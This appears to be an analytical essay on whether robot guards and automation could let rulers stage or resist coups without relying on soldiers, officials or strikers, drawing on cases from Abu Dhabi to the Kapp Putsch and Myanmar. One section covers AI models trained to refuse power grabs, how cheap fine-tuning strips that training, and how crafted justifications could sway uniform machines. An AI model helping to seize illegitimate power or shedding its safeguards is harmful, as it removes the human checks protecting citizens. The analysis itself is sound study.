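Holding a building is the domestic task most like what robots have done at the front. An armed robot at each entrance to a television station could keep out an unarmed crowd for as long as its operators were willing to fire. During a coup, that might be long enough if other army units are waiting to see who wins. But experts at the Institute for the Study of War, cited by ForUA, think robots cannot hold or clear territory alone. Stairs and closed doors stop many wheeled or tracked robots, and somebody has to decide which employees to let in. Soldiers trying to retake the building might also bring drones like those that stopped the 28 robots near Lyman.

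In 2026, Ukrainian operators used three aerial drones and two robots with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers who had occupied a few small buildings near Dobropillia (Noone 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*). No Ukrainian soldier came near them. A ruler could use the same method to kill people occupying a building, but would still have to send someone in to take them alive or keep the building intact.

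Guarding prisoners is further from anything robots do now. In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian robot near Lyman, because capture was safer than being shot. A robot can lead such men to Ukrainian lines, but soldiers then have to search them, feed them and lock them up. Prison guards do this every day with people who have not agreed to cooperate, and they also break up fights and take the sick to hospital. Robots could help guard a prison's outer fence long before they could do the guards' work inside.

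Patrolling looks easier, since Bidochko finds that ground robots do best on repeated missions with known routes and limited decisions. A robot could drive the same streets every night and report a gathering. Patrolling becomes difficult when people refuse to go home. At the front, an operator can shoot almost anyone who approaches, but police who did that in a city would quickly turn a small protest into a much larger one.

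## How Gulf rulers used foreign guards, and whether machines could be a more loyal guard

A ruler who doubts that local soldiers would fire on a local crowd can hire foreign soldiers. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest device for coup-proofing, or arranging armed forces so that none can or will overthrow the ruler. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, which recruited Scandinavians and later Englishmen. Gulf monarchies still hire foreigners for this purpose, and a guard of machines might solve some of the problems these monarchies have had with them.

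### Foreign soldiers in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain

In 2010 Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and now president of the UAE, hired Erik Prince to raise a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers. Prince had founded Blackwater, an American security company whose guards killed civilians in Baghdad in 2007. *Secret Desert Force Set Up by Blackwater's Founder* (Mazzetti and Hager, 2011) puts the price at $529 million, and the private security blog Feral Jundi gives the contract's term as June 2010 to May 2015. That comes to about $132,000 a year for each soldier. The recruits, mostly Colombians, earned around $150 a day, so less than half of the money could have gone to them.

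The company's documents listed special operations, defending oil pipelines and skyscrapers, and putting down internal revolts. One described controlling a crowd armed with clubs and stones. Emirati officials were thinking partly of the labour camps that housed the Pakistanis, Filipinos and other foreigners who did most of the country's work. Prince told his recruiters not to hire Muslims, because he thought Muslim soldiers might refuse to kill other Muslims.

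A few months after the first recruits arrived, the armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to save their presidents from mass protests. Dustin Dehez, an expert on mercenaries, suggested in DW's *Guns for hire* (2011) that Abu Dhabi might expect foreigners to be more obedient. But he thought contractors from Western armies might also refuse to fight unarmed civilians.

The battalion fell well short of the plan. Some recruits had never fired a weapon, others lost their jobs over drugs or poor conduct, and the recruiting firm struggled to find replacements. Prince's company cut the target to about 580 men and added a platoon of South Africans. Its trainers had expected only to advise, but realised they would have to fight beside the recruits. By May 2011 the battalion had not carried out a single mission. The UAE's armed forces acknowledged only that the company gave them "operational, planning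 and training support", according to The National's *Military contractors' role clarified*. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that the UAE had sent about 450 Latin American soldiers to the war in Yemen, so the foreigners were of some use abroad, but it is still unknown whether they would have fired on a crowd in Abu Dhabi.

Bahrain tested its foreign police against mass protests in 2011. A Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population there, and it has long recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen into its police. In February protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital. Riot police drove them out at night and killed four people, but the government pulled its forces back two days later and the crowd returned. In March about 1,000 Saudi troops and 500 Emirati police arrived to support the government, and Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout again. In July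 Al Jazeera reported that Bahrain had recently recruited at least 2,500 former Pakistani servicemen, increasing its riot police and National Guard by as much as half.

Bahrain's foreign policemen did not join the protesters, and many could not talk to them. This matches the theory's prediction, but Sunni Bahrainis in the security forces also stayed loyal, so religion may have mattered more than nationality. Despite this loyalty, the king had too few men. He needed help from two neighbours and then thousands of recruits, all of whom needed pay and housing.

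### Saudi Arabia's second army

Saudi Arabia recruits its guard at home. Its National Guard is separate from the regular army and descends from the tribal fighters with whom Ibn Saud founded the kingdom. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) found that the guard still drew on the tribes that had stood by him during a revolt in 1929. In 1998 the guard had eight brigades and the army had nine. The government had put the army's main bases near the borders and most of the guard's larger units around Riyadh, so that army troops marching on the capital would have to get past the guard. The guard has since outgrown the army, with about 130,000 people to the army's 75,000, according to recent estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

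Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, found that rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used the same five measures to prevent coups. They filled the most sensitive posts with people tied to them by family, tribe or religion. They created parallel armies, and several security agencies that spied on the regular officers and on one another. They spent heavily on all this, and they also gave regular officers good technical training. Quinlivan argues that training helps prevent coups because well-trained officers understand how much can go wrong. They conclude that they need more units, so they have to approach more people, any of whom may report them.

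A parallel army does not have to be able to win a civil war. According to Quinlivan, it has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight any disloyal troops near the ruler. The trouble is finding enough people to trust. In an orderly country such as the United States, about two police officers per thousand inhabitants are enough, while Northern Ireland during its conflict needed up to 20 members of the security forces. Syria's ruling Alawites made up 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have come to

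1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7

per thousand Syrians, since men of that age were 11.4% of the population. The Saudi royal family, at about 0.2% of its country's population, could supply only 0.3 per thousand by the same method.

A guard therefore tends to be less carefully chosen as it grows. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single brigade in 1980, and Saddam Hussein increasingly staffed it with men from his home town, Tikrit. When he needed it to fight Iran, he enlarged it to 28 brigades, and Tikrit did not have enough men to fill them. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, he created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

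Machines would remove this limit, because a factory can make the ten-thousandth robot as obedient as the first. A ruler with no large tribe or sect to draw on would gain the most. Hiring foreigners solves the same problem, but good recruits can soon run out, as Prince's recruits show.

### How a guard can cause the coup it is meant to prevent

Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, half of them successful. Syria had fifteen successful coups in 21 years, but none after Hafez al-Asad took power in 1970. Neither Saddam nor the Asads fell to a coup. An American invasion ended Saddam's rule in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son in 2024. But Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, and coups had become rarer in other Arab countries too, so we can't tell from his cases how much the parallel armies helped these regimes survive.

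The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested this more broadly in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She studied counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up armed forces outside the regular military's command. Coup attempts were more likely to fail against rulers who counterbalanced. But officers did not attempt fewer coups, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

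Officers may see a new force as a threat to their budget and standing, and stage a coup before it is strong enough to stop them. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment that answered to him and got better treatment than the army. Army and police officers overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad, and the coup's leaders later named the guard among their grievances. The regiment fought for several hours at the presidential residence before it surrendered. A robot guard could provoke officers in the same way, perhaps more strongly, since they would suspect that the ruler planned to do without them altogether. The ruler would be most at risk after announcing the machines and before they arrived.

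Counterbalancing also works better against some plotters than others. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied the Middle East and North Africa and found that the best defence depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers. The two groups have different motives and opportunities. Ülgül and Demir concluded that a country like Turkey has to use several methods at once.

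A ruler's guard can itself become a threat. In 1984, while Hafez al-Asad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat moved to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, the largest force in Damascus, which Asad had created to protect himself. Asad brought in other elite units, and the two sides faced each other for a month. Quinlivan writes that the sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies, and Rifaat gave way after meeting his brother face to face. If Rifaat had commanded robots, the sheikhs could not have appealed to his troops to leave.

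Replacing guards with machines would protect a ruler from disloyal soldiers but not from a disloyal commander, who might become more dangerous. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, seems to have worried about the commander of a human guard. In November 2017 he removed and detained Prince Mutaib, the minister in charge of the National Guard, whose father had commanded it for decades. A ruler might try to avoid the problem by commanding the machines personally, but would still need someone to take over when he was asleep, travelling or ill.

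### Why a small force can sway an army

The size of a guard matters less if other units would rather not fight. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that each unit tries to end up on the winning side. This makes a coup a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers may back the side that looks likely to win even if they prefer the other, so the same army can unite behind either the president or the coup.

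Singh studied Ghana's coups in detail and collected data on 471 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. About two thirds of the attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with about two fifths of those led by middle-ranking officers and fewer than a third of those from the lower ranks. Generals probably succeed more often because they can call meetings, issue orders and sound as if the outcome is settled. Firepower doesn't easily explain the difference, since generals seldom command tanks directly.

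Niger's July 2023 coup fits the theory closely. The commander of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, locked up the president with a force that reportedly had about 700 men. The presidency announced that the army was ready to attack the guard, but the next day the army's command backed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation between the forces.

A unit that is certain to obey can settle such a contest. Suppose there are ten units near a capital, and one is made up of machines that will always obey the president. The other nine commanders will each support the president only after seeing enough other units do so. The most willing commander needs to see one, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. The machines bring in the most willing commander, those two units bring in the next, and eventually all ten support the president. Without the machines, none of the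 nine commanders would support the president, because each would be waiting for at least one other unit to do so first.

But if the second commander needs to see three units instead of two, the process stops with the machines and one ally. The result depends on how reluctant the commanders are, which the president may not know. The commanders also have to believe the machines will obey. If they think someone might jam or hack them, the machines won't influence their choices until the fighting starts.

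Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how a small force can lose this contest. The Turkish General Staff said 8,651 soldiers took part, about 1.5% of the military's personnel. They had tanks, helicopters and jets, and they forced state television to read out their statement. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call, senior commanders condemned the coup on air, and large crowds came out to resist. By morning, soldiers on a bridge over the Bosphorus were surrendering. Some said they had thought they were on an exercise.

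Machines would not have surrendered on that bridge unless the people controlling them had ordered it. That might have made the night much bloodier, but it would not have stopped Erdoğan's call or the commanders' statements, from which the rest of the army learned that the plotters were losing.

### Whether a few battalions of machines would be enough

Forethought argues that a few battalions of autonomous machines loyal to a single leader could be enough for a coup, because a few battalions of soldiers have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

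How bold this claim is depends on the country. Suppose "a few battalions" means three of the size Abu Dhabi ordered from Prince, or 2,400 soldiers, and that one machine is equivalent to one soldier. The table compares this force with rough figures for each country's active military personnel from the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

| Country | Active personnel | 2,400 as a share |
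|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 8,200 | 29% |
| United Arab Emirates | 63,000 | 4% |
| Saudi Arabia, including the National Guard | 257,000 | 1% |
| United States | 1.3 million | 0.2% |

In Bahrain, 2,400 machines might hold the capital even if most of the army opposed them. In the other three countries, they would lose any long fight against the rest of the armed forces, so they would be enough only if nearly all other troops stayed in barracks or the fighting ended before distant units could arrive.

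Armies in established democracies seem unlikely to stand aside. Forethought itself points out that such countries rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Singh's terms, everyone there expects a coup to fail. A president who sent machines to close the legislature would have to change that expectation within hours, while most officers and nearly every broadcaster were saying the coup would fail. The argument that armies would stand aside is stronger for countries such as Niger, where officers have seen coups succeed and can easily imagine another.

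A robot may also be much less useful than a soldier against troops with drones like the ones that stopped the robot assault near Lyman. Robots would do better against an unarmed crowd, though they couldn't make arrests.

A ruler guarded by today's ground robots would still depend on people. An estimate for Ukraine is about twelve people for each moving robot. At that rate, a guard of 100 robots would need about 1,200 people, more than Prince meant to recruit. Many of them would be mechanics and drivers, who need not be especially loyal. A Gulf ruler could hire foreigners to operate the robots, but the robots would stop if the operators walked out.

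### What disappears when machines pass on the orders

Autonomous machines would remove the officers in the middle as well as the soldiers at the bottom. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network in which each level breaks an order down into smaller ones and passes them on. The people at each level mostly obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

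This room for judgment has mattered even when nobody gave a bad order. In 1983 Soviet early-warning equipment falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and did not pass the alert up the chain of command, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

In Torges's account, machines first replace the people who use the weapons. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take instructions from it, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. Next, a lead drone could receive a general task, such as suppressing air defences in one area, and divide it among a swarm. If machines took over each higher level, only the person at the top would remain. An order from that person, or from anyone who had hacked the system, would then reach the whole force without going through anyone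 who could object.

Suppose a division has three brigades, each with three battalions, each with four companies. When its general gives an order, 48 officers have to pass it on or carry it out:

3 + 9 + 36 = 48

If machines replace the company and battalion commanders, only the three brigade commanders remain between the general and the weapons. If machines replace them too, no officers remain in between. Torges argues that the danger grows well before that point, because it is much easier to compromise a handful of people than a thousand.

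Nuclear weapons already put enormous force in the hands of a few people, and Torges takes three safeguards from the way states control them:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. States use cryptographic codes for this and protect the systems that carry the orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoids a flaw that all the weapons share.
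- **Soundness of command** checks whether the order itself is acceptable, either by requiring more than one person to approve it or by letting those further down refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Rulers have good reasons to want the first two, which protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. They often resist soundness of command, because it limits what they can do. American nuclear policy supports Torges here. Many steps in handling and launching nuclear weapons require two people, but the president can order their use without anyone else's consent.

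A ruler could split the robots among several commanders so that a hacker or traitor could seize only some of them, but each commander could then refuse an order or plot with the others. Saddam had the same problem with his guards. Forethought recommends that democracies divide control so that no single person can direct enough military AI for a coup. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, since a single supplier could make every machine secretly loyal to someone else.

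### Whether an AI guard might refuse

Software could also refuse its commander's orders, if its developers trained it to. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave, notes that with AI, people plotting to seize power might no longer need human helpers. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such plots, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts or elections can still hold that person to account, and whether the action depends on secrecy.

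The evidence that such training works is encouraging but indirect. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a rather different test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution helped too. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' results on the test and not in separate audits. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Neither publication covers what a model would do during a coup, and there seems to be no public evidence on that.

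Training can also be undone. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to change, but somebody who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can keep trying. An AI system's refusal is therefore a reliable check on a ruler only while the ruler does not control its training.

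Most military AI has no such training to undo. Forethought noted in 2025 that armies design these systems to follow instructions and make human operators responsible for obeying the law. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. Governments may also object to a supplier that sets limits. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government rejected any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

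Even a robot guard built to obey the law might not recognise a coup. An order to keep everybody out of a television station could come from plotters or from a government protecting the station against them. Soldiers can look out of the window, phone their families and ask one another what is going on. A robot might have only its orders and its camera, and Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade it. If every robot ran the same model, the same justification might persuade them all, whereas 800 soldiers would probably have disagreed among themselves.

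A model that refused orders too readily would cause a different problem. In Niger, the elected president needed protection from the commander who locked him up. A robot guard would have had to decide, perhaps within minutes, which of the two to obey. If it had stopped taking orders from anyone, the coup would have succeeded.

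## What strikes did to the Kapp Putsch and to Myanmar's junta, and what automation would change

Troops can seize a capital overnight, but they need other people to run it. In Berlin in March 1920, so many of those people refused that the Kapp Putsch collapsed within five days. After Myanmar's army took power in February 2021, huge numbers of people stopped work for much longer, but the army stayed in power.

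### Five days in Berlin

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men, so the government planned to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of First World War veterans. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to give up one of the strongest units, the Ehrhardt Brigade, which had about 5,000 men. He joined forces with Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia.

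The brigade marched on Berlin during the night of 12 March. The defence minister asked the army's commanders to stop it, but nearly all of them advised against fighting. According to Mährle's *Reichswehr gegen Reichswehr?*, this was because they had few reliable troops near Berlin and feared that a battle would split the army. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled before dawn on Saturday 13 March, leaving behind a call for a general strike.

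Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, passed the call to the press. He recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)* that he also put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat, because he knew a decree looked bare without one. When a man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades asked if he would work for Chancellor Kapp, Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left with the stamps.

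According to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, Kapp's daughter came to the Chancellery that day to draft the new government's manifesto but found no typist or typewriter, and the manifesto missed the Sunday papers. Kapp also asked the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, for ten million marks. The bank refused because no authorised official had signed the request. All the undersecretaries in the ministries had declined to sign, and the cashier rejected Kapp's own signature as worthless. *Kapp Putsch*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that Kapp ordered Ehrhardt, the brigade's commander, to take the money, and that Ehrhardt reportedly answered that he was an officer, not a bank robber.

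The strike began in Berlin on Sunday and spread across the country on Monday. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, puts the number of strikers at 12 million, about a fifth of Germany's population. Trains and trams stopped, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, and no newspapers appeared. Berlin also lost its electricity, gas and water, according to *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch* in the online collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI). Military units in the city could communicate only by courier.

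Kapp offered the unions a place in his government, and when their leader Carl Legien refused, he threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot. Freikorps soldiers fired on strikers in several towns, but the strike continued. The security police eventually demanded that Kapp resign, and he did so on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as a military dictator, but his commanders deserted him and he resigned the next day.

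### What historians think defeated Kapp

Historians in East and West Germany disagreed about who defeated the Kapp Putsch. In West Germany, Johannes Erger's 1967 history persuaded many that officials had defeated it by refusing and delaying, and that the strike alone would have been too weak. East German historians gave most of the credit to the Communist Party. In *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review in a Marxist journal, Czitrich-Stahl and Holze reply that the Communists had too few members to have led such a strike. The party had also rejected the strike at first and joined a day late.

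Brecht blamed the putsch's collapse equally on the shallowness of Kapp's plans, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most top officials. According to Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*, the historian Richard Watt attributes the collapse to Kapp's incompetence and the strike, while Chris Harman puts more weight on workers who went beyond striking.

The order of events partly supports Erger. The officials' refusal hurt Kapp on Saturday, before the strike had stopped anything. But officials were less united than Brecht's account suggests. Many in the eastern provinces served Kapp, and Prussia later removed 88 district heads because they had been willing to follow him. Others sympathised with him but waited to see what would happen. If the trams had been running on Monday, some of these might have gone to work for him.

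The army was divided too. It did nothing to stop the putsch, although some officers refused to obey Kapp, as GHDI's *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920* notes. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze describe Rainer Pöppinghege's finding that the strike and armed workers in the Ruhr kept a sympathetic general, Oskar von Watter, from openly joining the putsch. The strike therefore seems to have worked partly through its effect on officers. Historians probably can't separate the contributions of the strikers, officials and army, because each group's refusal made it safer for the others to refuse.

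The strikers had much less influence over what came next. The unions continued the strike until 23 March to demand a purge of the administration and public ownership of key industries, but the government broke most of the promises it made them. Hans von Seeckt, who had argued against fighting the rebels, became head of the army.

### Why Myanmar's strikers did not bring down the junta

Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders on 1 February 2021. Two days later, doctors at dozens of hospitals stopped work and began what became the Civil Disobedience Movement. By May the junta had suspended more than 125,000 of the country's roughly 430,000 school teachers for taking part, a teachers' federation official told Reuters. Railway workers stopped most trains. Bank workers closed most private banks from 8 February, and their new union estimated that more than 6,000 had formally joined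 the movement. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18% in the year to September 2021, though the pandemic also contributed.

The junta avoided the problem that had defeated Kapp at the Reichsbank. On the day of the coup, it appointed a new central bank governor and detained one of the deputy governors. American officials froze about $1 billion that the junta tried to move out of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but it could still pay soldiers in kyat, the local currency, which the central bank could create. To stop banks running out of cash, the junta limited each person's withdrawals to two million kyat (about $1,400) a week. The kyat had lost more than half its value by late September, but gas exports still brought in over $1 billion a year in foreign currency.

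The junta dealt with its staff shortage mostly by punishing strikers and accepting worse services. In March soldiers and police raided a railway compound in Yangon and drove striking workers' families out of their state housing. The junta opened military hospitals to civilians, hired new teachers and prosecuted doctors. By August its forces had killed more than 1,000 people, according to the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Burmese human rights group.

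The doctors' and teachers' strikes hurt the public far more than they hurt the generals. The army had built its own substitutes for the rest of society, including hospitals, companies and banks, long before AI could provide any. Many soldiers' families also lived on bases where officers could watch them.

Many individual soldiers did leave Myanmar's army. Ye Myo Hein, a Burmese analyst, estimated in 2023 that the army had only about 150,000 people and had lost at least 21,000 to death, injury, desertion and defection. But no large unit changed sides, so the officers never faced the choice that had divided German officers. In late 2026 the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, still leads the country, but he is fighting a civil war and controls only part of the territory, and the strikes may have helped to limit his control.

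### How a strike exerts pressure

A strike is partly a contest of endurance: strikers win if they can go without pay for longer than the ruler can go without their work. Kapp could last only a few days because he had no money for his soldiers, few officials accepted him, and most of the army was still undecided. Most strikers had lost only a few days' wages by then.

In Myanmar the contest went on for months, which favoured the junta because it had an income. Supporters raised money for striking civil servants through donations and an online lottery. Paying 100,000 strikers $50 a month each would have cost $60 million a year, a large sum to raise in secret but only about 6% of what the junta earned from gas.

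How much a strike threatens a ruler depends on whom it harms as well as how soon. If teachers strike for a year, children may suffer for decades, but the government can still pay its troops on time. A few central bank officials who authorize payments can do a new ruler more harm in a week than 100,000 teachers can, provided that the ruler can't replace those officials.

High unemployment makes strikers easier to replace. Schneider argues that it was an illusion to expect German workers to repeat the 1920 strike when Hitler took power in 1933. About six million people were out of work, the labour movement had split, and many workers had given up hope. Hitler had also been appointed legally, so officials had no rival government to obey. If AI causes mass unemployment, it could weaken strikes even in jobs that no machine can do, because more people would be waiting to take them.

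### Which of the 1920 stoppages would still work

Kapp would avoid some of his problems in 2026. A language model could write his manifesto in a minute, and he could publish it without a printer. Telephone exchanges have connected calls automatically for decades. Passwords and cryptographic keys have replaced many of the stamps and signatures, though a usurper would still need somebody to hand over the credentials.

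The table gives rough estimates of how long other services could run in late 2026 if all their staff left at once. No one has tested this by emptying a national control room. Most of the evidence comes from strikes in which managers stayed at work, so it probably overstates how robust the services are.

| Service | How long it might run | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Days to weeks | A software fault |
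| Telecoms | Days to weeks | A software fault or power cut |
| Power dispatch | Hours to days | The first large fault on the grid |
| Rail | Hours on driverless metros, not at all elsewhere | No drivers, signallers or controllers |
| Ports | Hours | Nobody to secure containers or guide ships |
| Water | Days | Failed pumps, burst pipes, lack of chemicals |
| Hospitals | Not at all | Nobody to nurse patients |

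Computers already process card payments and bank transfers overnight with little human help. People can also manage without banks for a long time. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept trading by passing cheques to one another.

A ruler cares more about who controls the state's own payments. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, resisted giving the DOGE team access to the system that pays most federal bills. The administration put him on leave, he retired, and the team gained some access within days. Unlike Kapp, the DOGE team worked for an elected president. But the administration got past Lebryk's refusal by removing one official, and payments continued throughout, whereas Kapp could not find a single undersecretary to sign.

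**Telecoms.** Nearly 40,000 workers at the American telephone company Verizon went on strike for almost seven weeks in 2016. Managers and temporary staff filled in, and the network kept working, though customers waited longer for repairs and new connections. A network with no staff at all would eventually develop faults. In December 2018, for example, a software certificate expired in equipment used by the British operator O2, and about 30 million people lost mobile data for most of a day.

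**Power dispatch.** A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and software already adjusts many generators every few seconds. People take over when something unusual happens. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers took until the next morning to restart power stations and reconnect the grid piece by piece. Few people do this work. In spring 2020 New York's grid operator housed 37 operators and support staff at its two control centres to protect them from COVID-19, and they kept the grid running for a state of about 20 million people.

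**Rail.** During the French pension strikes of December 2019, most of the Paris metro closed or ran a reduced service, but the driverless lines 1 and 14 ran normally, with people still in their control rooms. Main lines need far more staff. When about 40,000 British rail workers, including signallers, went on strike in June 2022, only about a fifth of trains ran.

Cranes and vehicles at some container terminals in Rotterdam run without anyone on board, but workers called lashers still fasten containers to the ships by hand. In October 2025 a few hundred lashers went on strike and stopped most of the port's container handling for several days.

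Water pumps and treatment works can run unattended for a while. When about 29,000 British water workers went on strike for around a month in early 1983, most homes still had running water. But the authorities told millions of people to boil it, and repairs to burst pipes were delayed.

**Hospitals.** AI can write notes and read scans, but it cannot turn a patient over or stop a haemorrhage. In February 2024 about 12,000 of South Korea's trainee doctors, more than 90% of the total, walked out over a plan to admit more medical students. Large hospitals cut surgery by about half, and the government sent in military doctors. Many trainees stayed away for over a year without bringing the government down, so being hard to replace doesn't necessarily give workers power over a ruler.

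AI agents could lengthen these times most for payments and telecoms, where many faults are in software. There seems to be no public record of a country using AI agents to run such a network through a strike. The services also depend on one another. Mobile masts usually have batteries for only a few hours, and most water pumps need electricity, so if the grid failed on the second day, many of the other services would soon fail too.

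### Whether automation ends the strike threat

The online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that strikes get much of their power from the economic losses they cause. Strikes lose that power if a country can produce almost as much without its workers. Von Knebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Tearing at the Seams?*, drawing on research into why democracies arose.

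Suppose that a general strike would cut output by 70%, and that a ruler would fall after losing the equivalent of 3.5 days of full output. The strike would succeed in five days. If machines could do four fifths of the strikers' work, it would cut output by only 14%, and the strikers would have to hold out for

3.5 ÷ 0.14 = 25 days

Many people can afford to lose a week's pay to stop a coup, but far fewer can afford to lose a month's.

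This calculation assumes that each worker's absence does about the same damage. If the workers still needed include the grid's dispatchers, their refusal could stop nearly all output. Automation may therefore take leverage from millions of workers and give more to a few. If it took at least 20 of New York's 37 people to run the grid, 18 could stop it by refusing to work.

A small group of power workers helped to bring down a government in Northern Ireland in May 1974. Protestant unionists who opposed sharing power with Catholics called a strike, and workers at the power stations cut the electricity supply. Paramilitaries also blocked roads and intimidated people into staying at home. The British army advised that it could not run the power stations without their technical staff, and the power-sharing government collapsed after two weeks. The strike was against a lawful government, so such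 leverage does not always protect democracy.

American air traffic controllers were also few, highly skilled and in control of an essential service, but they lost their 1981 strike. About 13,000 walked out, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. The government cut the number of flights and had enough substitutes to keep many of the rest going: about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 people from the military.

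The political theorist Timothy Mitchell describes a similar limit in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). Coal miners and railwaymen gained power because a country's energy had to pass through a few places where they worked. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could send tankers by another route if one port closed. By the same reasoning, a few engineers have a lot of power if they run the only control centre, but much less if the ruler has a second one with loyal staff. They are also easy to find and arrest. Automated systems still need maintenance, but a strike by maintenance staff may take weeks to disrupt them, and a coup can be over by then.

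Automation could also hide how many people oppose a coup. On the morning of 13 March 1920, Brecht passed crowds going to work who did not yet know about the coup. By Monday, any hesitating officer could see from the empty tram lines that Kapp did not control Berlin. If automation had kept the lights on and the trains running, the same officer might have concluded that the city had accepted him. Opponents would then have had to show their numbers in the streets, where Kapp's soldiers could shoot at them.

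## Whether AI income could free rulers from taxpayers, as oil did

Workers have some influence over a ruler even when nobody strikes, because taxes on their wages fund much of the ruler's spending. Oil has let some rulers do without this money. AI might do the same for rulers without oil if it brought the state enough income.

Kings in early modern England and France had to bargain with the people they wanted to tax, and many historians think parliaments gained power from these bargains. The ruler of a rentier state can avoid such bargaining by funding the government from oil sales, mostly to foreigners. Citizens who pay little tax may also have less reason to ask how the ruler spends the money.

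### How oil pays for Kuwait's government

In the year to March 2026, Kuwait's government took in 16.45 billion dinars (about $53 billion), according to finance ministry figures published by Kuwait News. Oil provided 13.6 billion dinars, or 83%. The other 2.9 billion includes fees as well as taxes, so taxes provided less than 18%. Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax. The International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) recommends that Kuwait introduce a value-added tax and extend its 15% company tax to all domestic companies.

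Much of Kuwait's oil money reaches citizens as government pay. The government spent about 15 billion dinars on pay, more than its entire oil revenue, and 4.2 billion on subsidies. The state "employs nearly all Kuwaitis", according to the IMF, while foreigners fill most private-sector jobs. Foreigners make up about two thirds of the population and roughly four fifths of the workforce, and the government can deport those who cause trouble.

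Kuwait's rulers therefore managed without their citizens' taxes, and without most of their labour, long before AI could replace either. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made Kuwait's government less accountable to the merchants. For decades Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers, but the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay well off but lose influence over the economy. Kuwait's citizens may already be in a similar position.

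### Whether oil really hinders democracy

Evidence from one country can't establish that oil was the cause, so political scientists have compared many countries. Ross scored 113 states from 0 to 10 for how democratic they were between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for income, religion and several other factors, he found that a state as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil.

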